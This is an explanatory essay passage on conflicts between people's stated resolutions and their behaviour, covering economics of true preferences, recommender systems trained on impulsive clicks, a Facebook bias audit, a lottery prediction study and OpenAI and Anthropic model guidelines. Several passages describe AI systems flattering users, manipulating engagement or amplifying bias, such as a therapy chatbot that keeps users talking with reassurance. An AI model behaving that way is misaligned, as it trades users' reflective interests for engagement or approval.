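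Over the whole month, on the same figures, 22 orders in 30 evenings favour "given up" by about 20 to 1, and the observer's confidence that he is committed falls from 90 per cent to 31. But this assumes that all committed people are equally likely to lapse. Suppose instead that half of them have a weak habit and order on 30 per cent of evenings, while the other half have a strong habit and order on 70 per cent. The average is still 50 per cent, but the month now favours "given up" by only about 1.5 to 1. The observer should remain 86 per cent confident that he is committed and conclude that, if he is, he probably has a strong habit.

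So counting more orders may not help much, since a strong habit and an abandoned resolution can produce similar logs. Behaviour that a strong habit does not explain would be more useful evidence. The table starts from the 84 per cent left after the first week, and its figures are also invented.

| What he does | Committed people who would do it | People who have given up who would do it | New confidence that he is committed |
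|---|---|---|---|
| At noon, removes a block on late orders that he had asked for | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Defends the orders when he is calm | 10% | 50% | 52% |
| No longer regrets the orders | 15% | 60% | 57% |

Any one of these would lower the observer's confidence far more than the week of orders did. A craving can explain why he orders ice cream at eleven, but not why he removes the block at noon, when he doesn't want any. The changes in the table are likely to occur together, so the observer shouldn't multiply their effects as if each were independent evidence. Each could also have an innocent explanation. The block might have stopped him ordering dinner after a late shift, or he might have grown tired of being annoyed with himself.

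The user regrets his orders. If 85 per cent of committed people would feel such regret, and so would 40 per cent of people who had given up, his regret raises the observer's confidence that he is committed from 84 per cent to 92, which more than cancels the effect of the week's orders. That fits Sheeran and Webb's finding that people are more likely to carry out an intention if they expect to regret failing.

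The calculation leaves out a third possibility, that he is only weakly committed to the resolution and doesn't mind breaking it when he feels like it. It also relies heavily on how he feels in the morning, and some economists doubt that his morning feelings deserve more weight than his late-night ones.

### Does he have a true preference?

Economists have traditionally measured how well off people are by whether they get what they prefer, and inferred their preferences from their choices. This works badly if choices depend on things that seem irrelevant. In a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. Whatever time the snack was due to arrive, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose late in the afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. Their hunger when they chose was no reason to want a different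 snack a week later.

Behavioural welfare economics deals with such cases by treating some choices as errors. The best-known example, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008), recommends arranging people's options so that they tend to choose what makes them "better off, as judged by themselves". For example, a cafeteria might put fruit where customers will see it before the cake. Thaler and Sunstein count a decision as bad if people would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. On this approach, the user's true preference is whatever he would choose under those conditions, so if he would skip the ice cream, his orders for it are errors.

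Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational chooser inside an error-prone psychological shell. Removing the shell's mistakes is supposed to reveal a consistent set of preferences. They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. In that case price ranks the options objectively, but nothing similar ranks an apple against a Mars bar.

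They ask us to imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but perfect information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he might still be unable to work out by reasoning which matters more. If he can't, he makes no mistake by taking whichever he feels drawn to, and that may depend on the display, as it does for Joe. So removing all of Joe's errors might not reveal a fixed preference.

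The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can learn what matters most to Joe without assuming any such inner chooser. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. This resembles the argument that the user's morning regret shows he is still committed.

In *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer that Joe may also care about small pleasures, and may value spontaneity as well as sticking to resolutions. When he notices his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had come to the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking Joe which of these moments shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when we ask.

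*The econ within or the econ above* offers another defence of the idea of true preferences. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and argues that structural rationality makes sense of true preferences without an inner rational agent. We could then ask which of the user's conflicting attitudes fits better with the rest of what he wants. His resolution fits with his complaints about poor sleep and his request for help. But he could also make his attitudes consistent by deciding that ice cream is worth a bad night, so consistency alone may not settle which attitude he should give up.

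Infante and colleagues are right that regret alone can't show which preference is the true one. But Joe chooses between cake and fruit once, whereas the user's resolution covers many evenings. The user could think that ice cream is worth it on some nights and still think that 22 nights a month is too many. Someone could ask him at breakfast and again at eleven at night how many nights a month he would like to order it. If he says four both times, he has a steady preference about how often to order, and his orders go against it. If he says four at breakfast and thirty at night, he may have no single preference.

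### Do people admit to a lack of self-control?

Critics of the idea of an inner rational agent can still accept that some people choose against their own judgement. *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (Sugden, 2016) discusses a dinner party at which Thaler took away a bowl of cashew nuts because his guests were spoiling their appetites. The guests immediately thanked him, and Sugden agrees that they wanted the nuts removed. They knew they were having trouble resisting the nuts, so nobody had to guess what they would have preferred if perfectly rational.

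Sugden doubts that most unhealthy eating is like this. He imagines asking Jane, an overweight customer who usually picks cake, why she does so. She might say that she can't resist it. Or she might say that she enjoys cake and doesn't care about living to a great age, that she will eat better in a few years, or that her grandparents were fat and lived long lives. Some of these answers may rest on poor reasoning, but Jane admits to acting against her own judgement only in the first. She might even say that she has resolved not to eat cake often but doesn't believe in being "obsessive" about her resolutions. Sugden argues that if she says this when she is calm, we can't claim that eating cake goes against her own view of what matters.

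Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replied that many people do admit to a problem with self-control. He asked about 200 people online whether they had "any issue of self-control", and 70 per cent agreed. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, objected that the question covered every part of life and even the smallest problem, and that it nudged people towards agreeing by first stating that many people believe they have such an issue. He suggested looking instead at how many people use tools that restrict their own choices. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online customers offered a "panic button" that customers could use to lock themselves out of their accounts, and about 3,000 did so each week, or roughly one in 900.

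That is probably a better test than a vague survey question, but it will miss some people. Many customers of a betting firm may not have a gambling problem, and some who do may wrongly think they can resist. Sugden himself says people commonly fail to foresee how they will feel when tempted. So accepting a restriction is good evidence that someone wants help with self-control, while declining one is weaker evidence that they don't.

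The user already admits that he has a problem, so the case for treating his orders as lapses doesn't require working out what a perfectly rational version of him would choose. The case would be stronger if he also said, while ordering, that he wished he weren't.

### Is breaking a commitment to equality different?

The user suffers most of the harm from his orders, and he also gets the pleasure. Someone who knew all the facts could reasonably decide that ice cream in front of the television was worth some lost sleep. If the user decides that, he can drop the resolution without wronging anyone. The manager owes her applicants equal treatment, so she can't drop her commitment in the same way.

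Jane can also hold her resolution more loosely than the manager can. Jane can say that she isn't obsessive about avoiding cake and still be someone who tries to eat well, because a good diet has room for some cake. If the manager said that she believes in treating applicants equally but isn't obsessive about it, and lets herself favour group A on Fridays, she would be showing that she didn't hold equal treatment as a standard at all.

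Her past shortlists are weak evidence of whether her commitment is real, because she did not notice the pattern. Once she has seen the tally, her behaviour is better evidence of her commitment than the user's is of his. Every night he has to give up something he enjoys, so he may keep failing while he still cares. She could have a colleague remove the names from the files, which would be somewhat inconvenient but would not take away any pleasure that she would defend. If she refused, or agreed and then quietly put the names back, her behaviour would be harder to explain as a struggle with temptation.

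Defending the behaviour can also mean different things. If the user said calmly that the ice cream was worth it, that would suggest he no longer holds the resolution. Hardly anyone who avows equality would say that the extra places for group A in the manager's tally were worth it. The manager is more likely to say that the records weren't equal, or that applicants from group B tend to leave sooner. If she says the records weren't equal, she is disputing the facts and may still hold the principle. An employer could test that claim by having someone else compare the files without names. If she says group B tends to leave sooner, she is treating equal records differently because of group membership, and she would have to weaken the principle to call that fair.

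## What happens when software learns what people want from automatic behaviour?

Shopping sites, video apps and social networks commonly use people's past clicks, views and purchases to predict what they will click, watch or buy next, and choose what to show them based on those predictions. An observer can ask the user at breakfast whether he still holds his resolution, and an employer can have someone else compare the manager's files, but software that learns only from behaviour has neither of these checks.

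*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares software that learns from automatic behaviour to a party host. A guest finishes a bowl of chips, so the host assumes he wants more and refills it. The guest finishes that bowl too, and goes home wishing he had eaten less. The host was trying to please him and correctly predicted that he would eat the chips, but treated what he ate as a measure of what he wanted.

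### Predicting an act to find out a goal

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. This works well for milk. But the owner can't resist Doritos when they are in front of him, so he had kept only a few small bags in the house. Because he eats them all, the pantry orders larger bags, and then more of them. This happens even though, in this example, the manufacturer profits only if owners are happy with the pantry in the long run.

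They call this an inversion problem. The designer wants to know something about a person's mind, such as what he prefers, but has data only on what he does and has to work backwards from it. A submarine crew does the same with sonar when it works out how far away an object is from how long a sound takes to bounce back. Converting time into distance requires some physics, because the speed of sound in water depends on temperature, pressure and salinity.

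Inferring what people want from what they do requires a theory of how their goals lead to their behaviour. Without one, more data will improve predictions of what they will do but not inferences about what they want. Another year of the user's orders would help an assistant predict whether he will order ice cream tonight, but it wouldn't show whether he still holds his resolution.

The problem also arises when software imitates experts. Developers usually train programs that read X-rays on radiologists' diagnoses, although they want the radiologists' best judgement. Some studies suggest errors may be up to 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program that learns from every diagnosis will also learn from those made by tired radiologists, and Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues knew of no such program that allowed for fatigue. Software trained on the manager's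 shortlists to screen applications would likewise learn how she decides when she has two minutes for a file.

They don't conclude that software should ignore quick responses. Where a situation is predictable and people are well practised, automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones. The pantry's owner also revealed what he wanted by choosing to buy small bags, and he presumably gave that choice more thought than he gave to emptying them. A pantry that learned from his shopping would have served him better than one that learned from his snacking, without asking him anything.

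### Why longer use can mean less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* models the problem mathematically. Its platform is meant to make users as well off as possible, but it observes only how much they use it. Each user has an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", whose preferences can differ. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses a simple version in which system 2 decides whether to start and system 1 determines how long the user continues.

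Suppose a man opens a video app in the evenings, and the time each video takes would be worth 1 unit to him if he spent it on something else. The company keeps making the videos harder to stop watching but a little less worthwhile.

| Version of the app | Videos per session | Worth of each video | Net value of a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1.50 | 5 |
| First change | 20 | 1.20 | 4 |
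| Second change | 40 | 1.05 | 2 |
| Third change | 60 if he opened it | 0.95 | −3 |

The company sees his viewing double and then double again. After the third change he stops opening the app, because a session would leave him worse off. His evenings had been getting worse all along, but he kept coming back while a session was still worth something on balance. The model produces both long sessions that give people very little and changes that steadily increase use until people quit "cold turkey".

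Use can also rise because an app has improved. If the original videos became worth 1.60 each and the man watched 15 of them, a session would be worth 9 units instead of 5. So whether more use benefits him depends on how the videos changed, and the company can't tell that from his viewing time alone.

The man in this example fully controls whether he opens the app. The user who orders ice cream seems to have less control, since he struggles not to start. The model also assumes that each video has a definite worth to a person on reflection, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would question.

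### The Facebook audit

If people are more biased when they choose quickly, software that learns from quick choices should be more biased too. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, first tested this in the laboratory. They asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of 42, each recommended by a stranger. They assigned the strangers' names at random, so the race or gender a name suggested was no guide to the film. Some participants had fifteen minutes to choose, while others had five, with a clock counting down in milliseconds.

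Participants in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to share their race or gender. For those with more time, the gap was 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers then trained one ranking program on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first ranked films from a participant's own group about 2.7 places higher than other films, and the second ranked them about 1 place higher.

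In a repeat with 753 white men, participants showed no clear preference for their own group, and hurrying them did not increase it. Yet the program trained on their hurried choices still favoured own-group recommenders by 3.3 places, compared with 1.9 for the other program. Agan and colleagues explain that a program averages over many choices, so it can pick up a slight tendency that is hard to detect in the choices themselves. But they trained only one program for each condition, so chance differences between the two sets of participants may have contributed to the gap.

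The researchers then studied two Facebook programs that learn from different kinds of behaviour. News Feed orders friends' posts and learns from reactions such as likes and comments. People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from whom people add. In a survey of 300 Americans, people reported thinking more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, a modest difference of 0.22 standard deviations.

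In the main study, 662 American users shared their screens with an interviewer on a video call and went through the first 60 posts in their feeds. For each post by a person, they rated how much they wanted to see it, from 1 ("can skip") to 7, and the interviewer noted the poster's apparent race.

Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed ranked those from people of their own race 1.19 places higher. That is about 70 per cent of the 1.69 places a post rose when users wanted to see it one standard deviation more. Yet users said they wanted to see posts from people of their own race and of other races almost equally.

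The researchers also checked friend suggestions for 436 of the users and found no such gap. People of the user's own race appeared 0.24 places lower than others, a difference that chance could explain, and the data ruled out an own-race advantage of more than 0.19 places. The researchers then repeated the study with 200 people in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. News Feed again ranked the user's own group higher, this time by 1.11 places. The gap in friend suggestions was about a fifth of a place, but the sample was too small to rule out one as large as 0.84.

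These results are consistent with the idea that learning from automatic behaviour makes software more biased, but they don't prove it. The researchers could not see how either program worked, and the two differ in more than the behaviour they learn from. The comparison was also uneven, because users rated how much they wanted to see each post but only how familiar they were with each suggested friend. Someone could want to befriend one person much more than another who is equally familiar, so the friend-suggestion result does not show that the program matched what users wanted.

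Other explanations are less convincing. Users probably weren't hiding prejudice when they rated posts, because they didn't know that the study was about race. When the researchers asked 50 of them to guess its purpose, nobody mentioned race. Family members don't explain the whole gap either, since News Feed also favoured own-group posts from people outside the family. The American volunteers were mostly women and had an average age of 27, though weighting the results to match the national population made little difference.

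Agan and colleagues also suggest that posts from other groups suffer a "double penalty", because News Feed ranks them lower and users then react to them less. Own-group posts made up 44.7 per cent of the posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5 per cent of the first ten in their feeds, and 59.9 per cent of the last ten they had reacted to. But they also report that about 60 per cent of all the posts by people in these feeds came from the user's own group. If the percentages are comparable, own-group posts made up about the same share of users' reactions as of their feeds, so the evidence for a double penalty is much weaker than the evidence for the gap in rankings.

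### How software can enlarge a bias

Suppose the manager's employer trains a screening program on her past decisions. Imagine pairs of applicants, one from each group, whose files are otherwise identical. If she judges each file separately, at her usual rates of 30 per cent for group A and 22 per cent for group B, she will shortlist only the group A applicant in about 23 per cent of pairs (0.30 × 0.78) and only the group B applicant in about 15 per cent (0.22 × 0.70).

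The program would estimate a 30 per cent chance for the applicant from group A and 22 per cent for the one from group B. If it ranks applicants by those estimates, it will put the applicant from group A first in every pair. Group B got some of the places because the manager was inconsistent, and the program keeps her bias without the inconsistency. An employer who interviewed people from the top of the list down could easily treat group B worse than the manager did.

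Deleting the applicants' ethnic group from the data might not help much because, as Agan and colleagues point out, other details can often reveal it. For example, a program might learn from the manager's shortlists to prefer certain schools or addresses. Her avowal would have no effect, because the program learns only what she decided, not what she was trying to do.

Software can also change the behaviour it learns from. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that programs trained on behaviour favour fast, emotional reactions because these are frequent and consistent, and therefore easy to predict. People then see more of whatever provokes those reactions, and their responses become new training data. Her paper proposes this theory and doesn't test it, but she cites an experiment, MusicLab, that shows how such a loop can work. Participants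 saw songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. Songs that did well early on became more visible and gained still more downloads, and a song's popularity varied widely between groups that had started out identically. People's independent ratings of a song were a poor guide to how popular it became.

The same thing could happen to the user. If his assistant noticed the pattern and started suggesting ice cream at a quarter to eleven, he might order on 27 nights a month instead of 22. The log would then seem to show that he wanted ice cream more than before, although the suggestions had caused the extra orders.

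### What it costs to steer the software

Someone who dislikes what an app shows her can try to teach it by ignoring the videos she doesn't want. Shirali calculates when this is worthwhile. Suppose a tempting video is worth 9 units to her and a better one is worth 10, but the app shows her the tempting kind because it keeps people watching longer and most other users like it. If she refuses a tempting video, she loses 9 units now, but if the app then switches to the better kind, she gains 1 unit on every later video.

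In this model, refusing is worthwhile only if she plans far enough ahead. If *a* is the value of a tempting video and *b* the value of a better one, she has to take into account more than *b* / (*b* − *a*) videos, which here is 10 / (10 − 9), or 10. If she doesn't look that far ahead, she will keep watching the tempting videos, and the app will have trained her instead. If a tempting video is worth only 5 units, the number falls to 2, because she gives up less by refusing it and gains more by switching.

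Giving users another way to object makes steering the app easier. Suppose a user can tell the app she doesn't want more videos like this by clicking a button, which takes 1 unit of effort. If tempting videos hold her attention twice as long as the better ones, she now has to plan only 6.5 videos ahead. She no longer has to refuse every tempting video, because she can use the button to show what she wants even if she watches some of them.

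Shirali also applies the model to chatbots. A therapy chatbot might keep a user talking longer by reassuring him, while delaying real progress. The user would have to give up some reassurance now to teach the chatbot to be more useful later.

These results are mathematical and don't draw on data from real users. They assume that people know what each option is worth to them and that the app correctly interprets all their attempts to steer it. Real apps may learn more slowly, which would increase the burden on users. The user would find steering even harder, because he would have to resist ice cream at eleven at night to teach his assistant to stop offering it, and resisting is what he needs help with.

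### When past choices predict better than instructions

People can also tell an AI assistant what they want, but they often leave things out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. He meant what he said, but he didn't think to mention layovers. If he had never accepted a long one before, the assistant could have inferred from his past bookings that he didn't want one.

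An experiment with 267 American adults tested how well choices and instructions convey what people want. Each participant chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. Each participant then made 13 new choices. The researchers gave the participant's earlier choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading language model at the time, and the written instructions to another, and compared how many of the new choices each copy predicted. Participants had good reason to take both tasks seriously, because the AI's choices could determine their bonus.

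| What the AI had | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Two choices between lotteries where one was clearly better | 68% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The choices did better than the instructions, but only by 3 percentage points, which is less than one lottery in 13. Two choices did as well as the instructions if they were difficult or tested for a well-known inconsistency in how people treat risk. Two easy choices did not, presumably because nearly everyone makes them the same way.

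The instructions seem to have done worse mainly because people found them hard to write. Participants wrote 239 characters on average, while the AI wrote 1,546 when it described their preferences from their choices. The AI's descriptions worked about as well as the choices. The researchers also asked participants whether their instructions or their choices would represent them better. Where one was in fact better, only 56 per cent picked it, which is not clearly better than guessing.

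The average hides large differences between people. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of participants and instructions for 28 per cent, with a tie for the rest. Choices had the greatest advantage for people who often showed the inconsistency mentioned above. Someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $40, for example, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $40 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. The second pair just divides both chances by four, so on the standard theory of rational choice her preference shouldn't change. Her choices reveal this pattern, which a simple instruction such as "play it safe" would leave out.

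Sometimes the choices and the instructions pointed to different lotteries. When given both, Claude followed the instructions in 67 per cent of these cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49 per cent. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods may explain the difference, but they did not test this. Claude's prediction from the choices differed from its prediction from the instructions in 25 per cent of cases. Because there were only two lotteries, exactly one of the predictions was correct in each of those cases. Predictions from the choices were right 3 percentage points more often overall, so they must have been right in about 14 of those 25 points, or 56 per cent of conflicts. An AI that aimed only to predict accurately would therefore have had a slight reason to favour the choices.

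But the experiment measured only prediction. It counted a source as correct if it matched what participants chose later, so it could not show that those choices reflected what they valued. Suppose a participant writes "always take the higher average payment" and then repeatedly fails to do so because she miscalculates. An AI that copies her mistakes will score better than one that follows her instruction, although she might be grateful for the second. By the same measure, the user's order log would score better than his Sunday resolution. If the measure were what he says at breakfast about the night before, the resolution would probably score better.

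Choosing a lottery also differs from breaking a resolution. Participants had not committed themselves to any way of choosing, had no cravings to resist, and harmed nobody. Ellis and Huang say the results would be harder to interpret where people give too much weight to immediate pleasures or say what sounds acceptable, because their true preferences may then be unclear. The experiment gives good reason for an assistant to use a user's past orders to work out his usual budget or which yoghurt he likes, but it is much weaker support for treating those orders as a reason to ignore what he asked for.

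### Asking people while they scroll

Software can combine the two sources by asking people about their own behaviour. Agan and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask a small sample of users how much they want to see certain posts, and compare the answers with what they click. It could then find which kinds of post people click more or less than they say they want to, and adjust everyone's rankings to compensate. If the answers seemed unreliable, the platform could instead compare quick behaviour, such as pausing over a post, with slower behaviour, such as writing a comment. People probably would not endorse a bias that shrinks as they think harder.

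That method would help the manager if her bias appeared only when she was in a hurry. It would help less with Schwitzgebel's Juliet, who is biased even when she takes her time, because the software would give more weight to the choices she made slowly.

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension that asks users about their own feeds on YouTube Shorts, an endless stream of short videos. Users name topics they want to see more of or avoid, and the extension suggests others based on what they do. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, for example, it may ask whether she wants to avoid video games. It also asks her when it can't tell whether a video fits one of her topics, and occasionally shows her summaries of what she has been watching.

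Compass then tries to make the feed fit her answers. It hides videos on topics she wants to avoid. If fewer than 6 per cent of her recent videos match a topic she asked for, it searches for such videos and plays and likes them in a background tab, so that YouTube's program will recommend more. That program learns from behaviour, and Compass sends it the signals she might have sent if she had behaved as she wished. If that doesn't work, Compass inserts the videos itself.

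The researchers tested Compass for ten days with 15 people, who used it in up to five half-hour sessions. Eight had the full system. The other seven could set the same preferences on a separate page, but their version never prompted them and adjusted the feed only when they created a preference or pressed a button.

| Average result | Full Compass | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of videos on topics users asked to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
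| Share of viewing time spent on those topics | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Times each user refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |

People with the manual version created about as many preferences as the others did, but they didn't go back to them. One forgot the system existed, calling it "out of sight, out of mind". This fits earlier research that Barua and colleagues cite, which found that people rarely use the "not interested" buttons platforms already provide.

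Compass asked more questions than the manual version and also kept adjusting the feed without being told to, so the study doesn't show that people's feeds improved because they thought about their preferences. Barua and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the automatic adjustment. A system that asked once and then kept adjusting might have done almost as well.

It is also unclear whether users were better off. Those with the full system felt more in control of their feeds, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how purposefully they felt they had scrolled, how well they thought they had spent their time, or how much they saw of the topics they wanted to avoid. The last result matters most for someone trying to break a habit. The study had only 15 participants, recruited through personal connections and word of mouth, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

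A feed that matches someone's answers helps her only as much as those answers reflect what she wants. Compass asks most of its questions while people are scrolling, so their answers may be the kind of quick reactions it is meant to correct. If the user's assistant asked him about late-night ice cream while he was choosing a flavour, he might well tell it to show him more.

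## Which should an assistant follow when words and behaviour conflict?

When the user types "Order the usual ice cream" at eleven at night, he is also avowing what he wants, probably as sincerely as he did on Sunday afternoon. So the assistant has two statements to choose between, rather than a statement and a reflex. One is about how he wants to live and the other is about what he wants in the next half-hour, and both may well be true.

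In *Constructive Alignment*, a theoretical paper on how AI systems change what people want, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat such conflicts as normal. In their account, people have several layers of preference at once: short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments such as plans and personal standards, and abstract values. The order for ice cream expresses a short-term want, and the resolution is a longer commitment.

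His requests also differ in how much thought they show. Tapping "repeat order" takes almost none, and typing an order takes slightly more. If he types "I know what I said on Sunday, but order it anyway", he has remembered the resolution and decided to set it aside, at least for tonight.

The manager can give conflicting instructions too. Suppose she tells her assistant to treat the two groups equally and then asks it to "shortlist the way I usually do". She is asking for the good judgement she believes she has shown. She doesn't know that her usual shortlisting produces a gap of eight percentage points between the groups, so she doesn't know the instructions conflict.

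### Does a new request cancel the resolution?

Usually the latest instruction counts. A taxi driver who is told "the station" and then "no, the airport" should drive to the airport. By the same rule, Monday's ice cream order would cancel Sunday's request for help. But the user asked for help because he expected to want ice cream on nights like Monday, and if every order cancelled his request, it could never have any effect.

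The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, was revised on 29 October 2026 and has a rule for almost exactly this case. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the example is a user who has asked the model to stop him ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. The model should ask him one question and place the order if he confirms the exception. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should ask nothing, presumably because those are not the sweets he was worried about.

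In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that a later instruction from the same person overrides an earlier one, but only if the user makes the override clear. If the user asks for a cake "even though I told you not to", the model should order it without asking a question.

Mowshowitz accepts that this is a reasonable rule but thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly, by setting a rule that they can't later undo without considerable effort. Ulysses did something similar when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

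A firmer lock would suit someone who answers "yes" to every question without thinking, as the man who orders ice cream may do. But it would also make the assistant refuse an adult's request for dessert, and he might have a good reason he couldn't foresee on Sunday, such as a friend who has turned up in tears. A delay would be less risky. He could ask the assistant on Sunday to hold late orders of sweets for twenty minutes, and to make any change to that rule take effect at noon the day after he asks for it. He would have chosen the restriction himself, it would cover only one kind of order, and he could still phone the shop.

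OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) place developers' instructions above users'. A company that built a habit-breaking app might therefore be able to tell the model to keep a user's lock in place for an hour, even if the user asked it not to.

### Four policies

An assistant also needs a general policy, because most conflicts won't match an example its developers wrote down. It could follow the avowed value, follow the behaviour, weigh the two, or ask the person.

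Two more cases help test these policies. A café owner says he would rather not hire foreigners, but for ten years he has hired whoever made the best coffee. A woman says she loves jazz, but she skips nearly every jazz track and listens to disco songs to the end. The table shows what an assistant would do if it applied each policy mechanically.

| | Follow the avowed value | Follow the behaviour | Weigh both | Ask |
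|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night ice cream | refuse the order | suggest ice cream before he asks | order a smaller tub | check whether tonight is an exception |
| The manager's shortlists | rank both groups by the same criteria | repeat the gap | repeat half the gap | ask whether she wants equal treatment |
| The café's applicants | leave out foreigners | rank by skill | mark foreigners down a little | ask whether he wants foreigners on the list |
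| Music | play jazz | play disco | play some of each | ask before each song |

Following the avowed value works best when someone has thought hard about a choice she usually makes quickly, as the manager has, and it would give her the shortlists she says she wants. It works worst for the café owner's applicants, because the assistant would turn a prejudice he has never acted on into a hiring rule. It would also stop the user from making an exception to his own resolution.

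Behaviour is often the better guide to taste. The woman who skips jazz doesn't judge herself by whether she finishes a track, so what she plays is good evidence of what she enjoys. Likewise, someone who asks for short answers but always goes on to ask for more detail may prefer longer answers than he thinks.

But people can have goals about their own tastes. If the woman says she wants to learn to like jazz, her skipping it is no reason to stop playing it. If a novelist asks for harsh criticism but thanks the assistant only when it praises him, an assistant that learned from his thanks would end up flattering him. Following behaviour is a worse mistake with the manager, because the assistant would repeat her gap in every new batch of applications without her finding out.

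Weighing both words and behaviour makes sense when they are evidence about the same thing. A man who says he likes spicy food but always orders the mild curry probably wants something in between. The assistant can also show how it has combined what it knows. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a Model Spec example in which the model helps someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities the person has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it states these assumptions and lets the person correct them.

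The manager's principle is a standard and her record shows how far she has fallen short of it, so the two are evidence about different things. Suppose the standard calls for shortlisting 26 per cent of each group. A compromise halfway between that and her actual rates of 30 and 22 per cent would be 28 and 24 per cent, which nobody would have asked for. Applicants from group A would still be 17 per cent more likely to be shortlisted.

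Asking works well in the ice cream case. The user knows about both the resolution and the craving, a question takes a few seconds, and his answer is enough to decide what to do tonight. Asking works less well with the manager. If the assistant asks whether she wants to treat the groups equally, she will say yes and carry on as before. With the café owner, asking could do harm, because he may say that he doesn't want foreigners on the list and so begin to act on a view he had ignored for ten years.

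Each policy therefore suits only some decisions. An assistant can usually learn a person's tastes from behaviour and ask about conflicting plans for his own life. The two hiring cases need a different approach because the answer also affects the applicants.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models used in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, published *Claude's Constitution*, a statement of how it wants them to behave. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to consider what a person wants right now, the goal behind the request, and standards the person may not think to mention. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and pay attention to their long-term wellbeing.

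The constitution says that reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, a standard that also bears on broken resolutions. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if he has said that he wants to improve his own skills.

Suppose a user told Claude in January that he wanted to learn programming, and now asks for finished code every evening. Because of that goal, Claude might offer a hint first, or ask whether he just needs the program to work tonight. The man who orders ice cream is in a similar position, since his request would be unremarkable if he had never mentioned giving up sweets.

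It can be hard to know what someone would endorse on reflection, and a confident assistant could use that standard to justify almost anything. Anthropic says Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, should ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and should avoid paternalism and moralising.

OpenAI's Model Spec similarly warns, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that he might regret it and help him think it over. But it should not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. Under this rule, an assistant would have no authority to cancel the user's ice cream order, even if it correctly predicted that he would regret it the next morning.

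Both companies sometimes act without waiting for a person to say they want to change. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. In October 2025, OpenAI added a rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, and users cannot override this rule. OpenAI's models therefore have less freedom to follow a user's wishes about companionship than about what to eat.

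OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model may adjust its tone and style to hints from the user, but should become less truthful or objective only if the user explicitly asks for that. The October revision keeps this distinction. Infobae reports that it treats users' feedback and context as evidence of the style they prefer, but does not let the model assume that users want a slanted answer because it thinks they would like to hear one. The model could therefore write shorter comments in response to the novelist's reactions, but should not start calling a weak chapter strong because of them.

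The rules also limit what an assistant may do without being asked. Since September 2025, OpenAI has wanted its models to act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. Clubic notes that the model must not exceed that scope even to serve the user's interests. An assistant that followed this rule would not delete the shop's app without the user's agreement, even to help him keep his resolution.

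These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not fully follow the revised Spec. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

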